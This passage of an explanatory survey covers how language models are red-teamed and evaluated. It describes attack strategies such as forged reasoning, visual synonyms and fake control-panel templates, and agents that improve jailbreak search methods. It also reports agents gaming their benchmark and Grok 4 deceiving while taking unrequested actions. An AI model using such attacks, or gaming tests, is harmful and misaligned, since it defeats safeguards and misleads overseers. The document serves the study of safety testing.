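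Dziemian and colleagues list this kind of attack as the most successful strategy among human contestants in the 2025 competition, with a 4.3% success rate over nearly 14,000 attempts. The contestants may well have used it before GPT-Red did, because the competition ran in the last quarter of 2025 and OpenAI's announcement dates its progressively stronger attackers to roughly the first half of 2026. Ye and colleagues also cite 2025 attacks on models' reasoning. The strategy was probably new to GPT-Red and perhaps to OpenAI, but not to everyone.

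It is still impressive that training on success alone led an attacker to such an unobvious strategy. Training may have done more to make the strategy reliable than to discover it. When contestants used it, it worked only slightly more often than the average attempt, while OpenAI reports success rates above 95% against GPT-5.1. The two figures aren't directly comparable. Contestants planted their text in tool results and other outside material, most targets had their reasoning switched off, and the contestants' 4.3% figure includes every failed draft. OpenAI's figure is for direct prompt injections, and its test set for this class of attack came from an attacker that had specialised in it.

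Whether forged reasoning is a new strategy also depends on how attacks are classified. It is new in what it imitates, but the weakness it exploits makes it another example of impersonation. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a piece of text. They then planted 1,000 ordinary prompt injections in web pages and measured how strongly the target model registered each planted command as coming from the user. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the weakest signal and 70% in the group with the strongest. The same confusion about roles therefore seems to explain older attacks that imitate a user.

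The second way of sorting is more useful to a developer because it suggests where to look next. GPT-Red's search produced working attacks, while Ye and colleagues also had an explanation they could test on other kinds of attack.

### Coding agents that improve attack methods

An automated attacker could also look for better search methods. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of 33 published attack methods, the results of each, and a program for scoring new ones on a fixed computing budget. The methods belong to the same family as GCG and search for a string that forces the target to produce a chosen output. An agent read the earlier results, wrote a new search program, tested it and tried again, typically for about 100 rounds.

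One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 harmful requests that the agent had not seen, the best published method got the target to approve 47.5%. Two independent runs with Claude Opus 4.6 produced methods that reached 75% and 80%.

Better settings alone don't explain such gains. In another experiment, the agents developed methods on small, unrelated models, where the task was only to make the model output random text. The researchers then used these methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist such attacks. The best agent-written methods succeeded on 100% of the 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning.

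The researchers call the agents' algorithms novel in the paper's abstract, but write in the discussion that they "did not observe fundamental algorithmic novelty". The agents mostly combined parts of published methods and adjusted their settings. Their few original ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again. The two strongest agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same central idea. The researchers suspect it may be a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve even though better ones exist.

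The agents did much worse without the library, when they started with GCG alone but could still search the internet. *Claudini* measures progress by a loss, which is lower when the target is more likely to produce the required text. The best loss for Opus 4.6 rose from 0.12 with the library to 2.12 without it, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Opus 4.6 still beat the strongest published method, which scored 3.78 with its default settings, but only after finding another published method online. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings and made little progress.

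Some of the agents' more inventive ideas were ways to game the test. After running out of real improvements, Claude exceeded the length limit on the attack string and started new searches from its earlier best results. This improved its training score but did not help on unseen requests. GPT-5.5 found a way to put the required output into the starting input. The rules allowed this, but it defeated the purpose of the exercise, so the researchers told GPT-5.5 to stop and left that version out of the main comparison.

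*Claudini* attributes the lack of deeper novelty partly to the set-up, which required the agents to run a complete attack to test each idea, while a human researcher can investigate a half-formed idea with less work. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. The results show that agents can substantially improve known methods for finding attacks, but the attacks still use a known strategy, the optimised string, to reach goals that the researchers chose.

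### What people found first

Some of the clearest discoveries of new harms came from people who had no fixed target behaviour. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, report that testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found cases in which it unintentionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice. Nobody had to trick the model into doing this. A test only for forbidden words would have missed the problem, because the words could be harmless.

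Testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators found a new strategy for a known goal, getting past the defences against sexual images. They used visual synonyms, which are innocent descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the defences before releasing the system.

Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to understand new risks. They consider people especially useful when a system is so new that nobody knows what a good benchmark would measure. After the testing, according to OpenAI, staff have to decide whether a finding breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. When an automated attacker starts from a list of policy violations, someone has already made that decision.

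These cases are weaker evidence against automated attackers than they may seem. OpenAI chose them to illustrate the value of outside testers, and Ahmad and colleagues describe no automated search that looked for the same failures and missed them. The cases are also fairly old. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work, but GPT-Red's use of forged reasoning shows that an unusual strategy from an automated attacker can now be very effective.

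### Why human contests continue

Public contests have grown since then. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, October 2026) reports that the new version, designed for AI agents, offers $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the 2025 amount. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 such challenges as a source of the attacks it uses to test new models. It was still publishing results for new releases in November 2026.

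Contests are still worth running, partly because fixed sets of attacks quickly go out of date. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their contest with new scenarios and current models. Contests also bring in attackers who work differently from the developer's own attacking model. This matters most when the target was trained against one automated attacker and may have learned its style. GPT-Red is available only inside OpenAI, so anyone else testing a model needs other attackers.

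None of this shows that contestants find harms that machines can't. The organisers and their partners write the scenarios, so contestants mostly look for strategies and examples, much as GPT-Red does. Contestants also repeat themselves. Dziemian and colleagues found one group of 63 nearly identical attacks, from a single contestant, that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks shared a template that presented the whole interaction as a simulation with a fake control panel.

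The contest produced a few unusually valuable attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other targets, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest targets, worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that attacks on well-defended models exploit more basic weaknesses. A developer would probably learn more from a few of these attacks than from thousands of successes against an easy target.

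### What the judge does not score

A more general reason to doubt that automated attackers will find new harms is that they learn from a judge's score, which reflects what somebody decided to measure. If a failure doesn't count toward the score, training doesn't make it more common, and the system doesn't report it when it happens by chance.

Suppose a speech model imitates the user's voice in one conversation out of 1,000, and the judge reads only transcripts. An attacker that holds 100,000 conversations will cause the failure about 100 times but won't discover it, because the judge will mark every one of those conversations as a pass. A person who listened to 100 of the recordings would have only about a 10% chance of hearing the imitation, but if they did hear it, they would probably recognise at once that something was wrong.

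Giving each goal its own judge, as Beutel and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem. Even when a language model proposes the goals, it tends to start from a category that someone has named. In OpenAI's example, the category is illicit advice, and the model suggests goals such as eliciting instructions for stealing a car. These goals widen the range of examples within a known harm.

Supporters of open-ended auditing can reply that the judge doesn't need a complete list of possible failures. A language model can read a whole conversation and answer a broad question, such as whether the target did anything its developer would find concerning. It can apply general ideas of honesty or privacy to cases nobody described in advance, much as a human reviewer would. Auditors like Petri already combine specific scores with an overall rating of this kind.

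A broad judge will raise more false alarms, but it can still save a lot of work. In the speech example, suppose the judge takes the audio as input, catches all 100 imitations and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations. People would then have to check about 2,100 recordings, of which roughly one in 21 would be a real failure. That is tedious but feasible, unlike listening to all 100,000. Keeping full records also helps, because a developer who learns of a new harm can score old conversations for it.

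The reply works only if the evidence reaches the judge and the judge treats it as a problem. A judge that reads only a transcript can't notice a copied voice, however broad the question it is given. A judge may also share a blind spot with the target, particularly if both learned from similar data. The auditor still has to create a situation in which the failure can occur, and people influence which situations it creates through the instructions they write.

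Auditors have come closest to finding new harms when they revealed unexpected forms of known ones. Petri's audits found Grok 4 combining deception with actions nobody had requested. Both were already known concerns, but testing for each separately could have missed the combination. Anthropic also knew that models might report wrongdoing before it used Petri to study the causes, and the audits showed how little wrongdoing could prompt a report.

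## What automated attacks can and cannot show about a model's safety

A single valid attack proves that a model has a weakness, however long the attacker took to find it. A failed search proves much less, because a different attacker, or the same one with a larger budget, might have succeeded. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues write in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that testing can never prove a defence robust, only fail to prove it broken.

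People can still dispute whether an attack succeeded. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only public information. If Anthropic is right, the examples prove nothing about the safeguards, but it was judging its own product.

### How much a clean result shows

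If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no successes in 300 attempts, the bound is about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a target would pass a whole test without a single failure:

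| True failure rate | 250 attempts | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to expose a failure rate of 1% but would usually miss a rate of 0.1%. A run with no failures still gives some evidence about the true rate. Such a run is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%, so it hardly helps to tell those two rates apart.

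The bound on the attack success rate holds only for the distribution of attacks tested. If a model refuses 300 blunt requests for a PIN, that doesn't show whether it would also refuse a message that pretends to come from an administrator.

A low failure rate per attempt also gives little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. A target that passed all 300 attempts in a test could still have a 1% failure rate. OpenAI announced a 0.05% failure rate for GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts have a 39% chance of at least one success.

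### Why real attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. In practice, some requests are much easier than others. Suppose the average success rate is 1% because one request in 100 always works and the rest never do. A hundred attempts at each request would then succeed on 1% of requests, not 63%.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show something similar. According to VentureBeat, a prompt injection against the model as it operated a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been far more resistant than others. With safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%, and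 in a restricted coding environment it was zero.

An attack's success also depends on how the attacker varies its attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) proves that several replies to one wording of a request are never more likely to include a success than the same number of replies, each to a fresh wording. If a new wording takes no more compute than another reply, the attacker should use each wording only once. If it takes more, a handful of replies per wording is best. Some kinds of rewording are more useful than others. In an experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), 100 queries with variations built around code raised the success rate against one defence from 4.7% to 67.0%, while 100 queries with changes to individual characters raised it by only three percentage points.

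Test prompts written from templates cause a related problem, because a target that resists one will probably resist its neighbours. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean run then rises from 1% to roughly 3%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation.

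When an attacker revises its attack after each reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 messages. How much a failed campaign shows about the target's safety depends on how often the attacker succeeds against unsafe targets and against acceptable ones. If it beats 90% of unsafe targets and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable target as with an unsafe one. If it beats 85% of acceptable targets instead of 10%, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely. Failure is then weak evidence of safety, even though the attacker still beats 90% of unsafe targets.

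To estimate how often an automated attacker finds a weakness that is present, a developer needs to test it on a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attackers succeed against them.

### What a success rate leaves out

An attack's success rate means little unless we also know how many attempts it was allowed, how success was judged, which goals were tested and what access the attacker had. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% against Llama 2 13B and GCG scored 31%. The first method sampled 392 replies to each request and needed only one to succeed, while GCG got a single reply. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of success, 392 replies give a 98% chance of at least one success.

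One experiment suggests how much repetition alone can achieve. Researchers sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with settings that made its replies very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

That study's list of "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of its ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A target model can fail a test like this by complying with many of the requests without being dangerous.

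How much an attacker knows about a defence can affect the results as much as the attacker's goal. One defence runs the target twice, the second time on a harmless task, and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Nasr and colleagues' automated search beat it 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Results also depend on the judge used to decide whether an attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight judges on identical replies, and in one case the choice of judge changed which model looked more robust.

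### Success at every budget

Researchers can deal with the budget problem by plotting success against the number of attempts. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, count calls to the target, since every attack needs them and anyone can observe them. Their measure for a budget of B calls is

ASR@B = share of requests with at least one success in the first B calls

On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP led a best-of-N attack that makes random alterations by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls. After 100 calls, best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. A paper that reported only one of these budgets would have given a misleading ranking. The ranking also depends on the target, as the results for up to 100 calls show:

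| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B: success | Mean calls | GPT-4o: success | Mean calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with random alterations | 96.0% | 27.4 | 54.5% | 64.2 |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 28.5 | 78.5% | 29.2 |
| TAP | 91.5% | 16.2 | 85.0% | 27.5 |
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 2.5 | 98.5% | 3.8 |

ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and embeds it in another task, looks extremely efficient, but it may call its own attacker model many times before it sends anything to the target. A simple method that uses eight fixed templates to present requests as code also did well without an attacker model, succeeding on 95.5% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B and 89.0% against GPT-4o.

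In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead measure total computation, including the attacker's and the judge's. They point out that the success rate at ten attempts is 100% whether a model complies on the first attempt or only on the tenth. In their tests, template attacks succeeded on 99% of requests against the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 94% against one 14 times its size, but reaching 50% success took nearly three times as much computation on the larger model. With GCG, it took twenty times as much.

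Their results also show that testing with only one attacker can be misleading. After safety training, a small Qwen3 model failed on 75% of requests against PAIR, down from 98%, but on 67% against GCG, up from 36%. A developer would have concluded that the training worked if they had tested only with PAIR, or that it had backfired if they had tested only with GCG.

Computation is a better measure of the total resources an attack uses, but outsiders can only guess at it for closed models. The number of calls is probably the tighter limit for an attacker whose account may be banned. Neither measure corrects for a judge that misjudges whether attacks succeeded.

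### HarmBench and its successors

Mazeika and colleagues found that earlier papers had tested attacks in at least nine different ways, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the methods. HarmBench, their 2024 benchmark, provided 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of them involving images, along with standard judges and a fixed reply length. Developers may tune their attacks and defences on 100 of the behaviours but not on the other 410. In the first large comparison, of 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, no attack or defence worked well in every case.

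Researchers, including He and colleagues, still use HarmBench's requests, but newer projects have replaced other parts of the benchmark. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turns attacks from papers into runnable code. It keeps each method's original budget so that researchers can reproduce the published result, and it reports the average number of tokens per query alongside the success rate. It does not compare attacks under a shared budget, as He and colleagues do.

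Agents need tests that go beyond single messages, because an attack may unfold over many steps. In one case in *GreyZone* (2026), an agent first rejected a request. It then accepted a claim that the attacker had authorisation, and it contacted a second agent on the attacker's behalf. Confidential information eventually leaked. A benchmark of single messages would have recorded the first refusal as a pass.

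### Defences that passed fixed tests

The strongest evidence against relying on fixed tests comes from Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In October 2025 they reported attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attacks had success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose the attack method that seemed most promising, such as reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or gradient methods, and adapted it to that defence. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

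Two defences that change the prompt let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. PIGuard, a detector, did better than most defences but still failed against 71% of adaptive attacks. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the results.

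Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise. They note that in image classification, training has produced real robustness only when the attacks adapted to the model as it learned, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. This supports the case for self-play, but also suggests that its protection may be narrow.

The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The search had therefore missed weaknesses that people could find. This doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the search, because the comparison was between hundreds of people and one search method. The comparison also predates GPT-Red.

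These experiments assumed an attacker with plenty of computation. The researchers consider a defence insecure if a cluster of GPUs can break it within a day. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that making attacks expensive could protect a system as well as making them rarer. Which standard is better probably depends on the harm. If one success yields dangerous instructions that anyone can copy, a high cost deters only some attackers. A high cost may be enough if a fraudster has to pay again for every victim.

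### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A deployed model may receive billions of queries, far more than any developer can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast failures. For each query they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with p = 0.0001 will look harmless in an ordinary test. But the more queries a model receives, the higher the largest p among them is likely to be.

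Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to predict floods, describes how such maximums grow. It needs only the top end of the distribution, which often has a simple shape even when the rest doesn't. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and assume that the top scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard shapes for extremes. The highest score expected among n queries then rises in a straight line with log n:

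ψ(n) ≈ c + d · log n

The forecast comes from fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extending it. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance (p) of eliciting the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −log p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase in queries divides −log p by 1.5 again, so the forecast chance is 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

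To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

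Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but doesn't measure whether a model gives useful help. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies and searched them for a key term, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

The method can also help a developer with a fixed budget decide whether to attack with many queries from a cheap model or fewer from a stronger one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

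Forecasts become unreliable when future queries come from a different distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers that adapt to the model, and a sample of ordinary jailbreaks would not have predicted the effect of forged reasoning before anyone used it. A line fitted to ten points is also sensitive to which queries were in the test, and the test may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the relationship is linear. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the computation needed to estimate the underlying probabilities, but its forecasts also depend on new queries resembling the old ones.

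### Training and testing with the same attacker

Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red both to generate training attacks for GPT-5.6 and to test it. This is a form of contamination, in which overlap between training and test material inflates a score. The score can be inflated even if no attack appears in both training and testing, because a target can learn the patterns in an attacker's output.

Holding some attacks back from training shows whether the target has memorised the others, but the held-back attacks still share a style with the ones used in training. This test also gives the attacker no chance to adapt. The model fine-tuned on Rainbow Teaming's archives did far worse against a new search than against held-back attacks. Holding back whole settings or the strongest attacks is a harder test, and GPT-5.6 did much worse on it than on GPT-Red's usual direct attacks.

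An attacker that supplied none of the target's training data provides a better test, provided it really is different. Two attackers built from the same language model and the same examples will probably attack in many of the same ways. The separation also weakens if a developer repeatedly changes the target in response to one attacker's results, because that attacker has then in effect become part of the training process, even if none of its text was used. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold test sets and control access to them.

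Human testers are less likely to repeat an automated attacker's patterns, but their results depend heavily on who takes part and how long they have. For a release decision, new attacks by outsiders on the current model are more useful than another high score on an old set of attacks.

Some contamination is deliberate, because developers rerun old jailbreaks to check that earlier fixes still work. These regression tests are useful, but they offer no evidence about attacks that nobody has tried.

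### Release decisions in 2026

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 combined most of these methods. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test the safeguards. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

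According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new searches with its latest automated attackers to validate the improvements. Experts led some of the tests of Astra's hacking ability, and human testers supplied difficult requests.

The model refused 91.5% of those attacks, leaving other defences to handle the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI relies on classifiers that look for misuse, closer monitoring of high-risk accounts and a team that responds to new jailbreaks around the clock. It also limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers at first. The automated results were therefore one part of the case for release, alongside limits on what a successful attacker could do.

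Government evaluators use automated attacks too, but give experts a larger role. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the clearest account, covering the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The British team looked for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the team unreleased prototypes, the private reasoning of its monitoring models, and models with some safeguards removed. It also switched off account bans.

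The institute attacked in rounds, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each one. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports and found some of its universal jailbreaks by hand and others with automated methods. By the end, it could still find jailbreaks that evaded the full system, but developing one set off so many moderation alerts that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned first. Testing without bans was therefore a good way to find weaknesses but would overstate how easily an outsider could exploit them.

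The American team combined two ordinary software flaws with an attack on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The combination worked about half the time and could have given an attacker remote control of the computer. The team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws, but OpenAI credits the experts with working out how to combine them. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

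Expert testing is still useful even though models have improved. In 2026, the UK institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic also combines methods, and its June 2026 release document covers adaptive attackers, external red teaming and a live bug bounty, which pays people who find working attacks. The company also reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes an alliance of universities, researchers and regional experts that Microsoft set up to find emerging risks.

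People also decide what the automated systems should count as harmful. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the contractor Scale AI tests models for developers and governments. People wrote its 1,849 test prompts, and a language model judged the replies. The most permissive model, which was open-weight, gave harmful help on 44% of prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16%. When the model being tested is a coding agent that can build and run tools, cyber experts judge whether the result is dangerous, based partly on what the user requested. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target.
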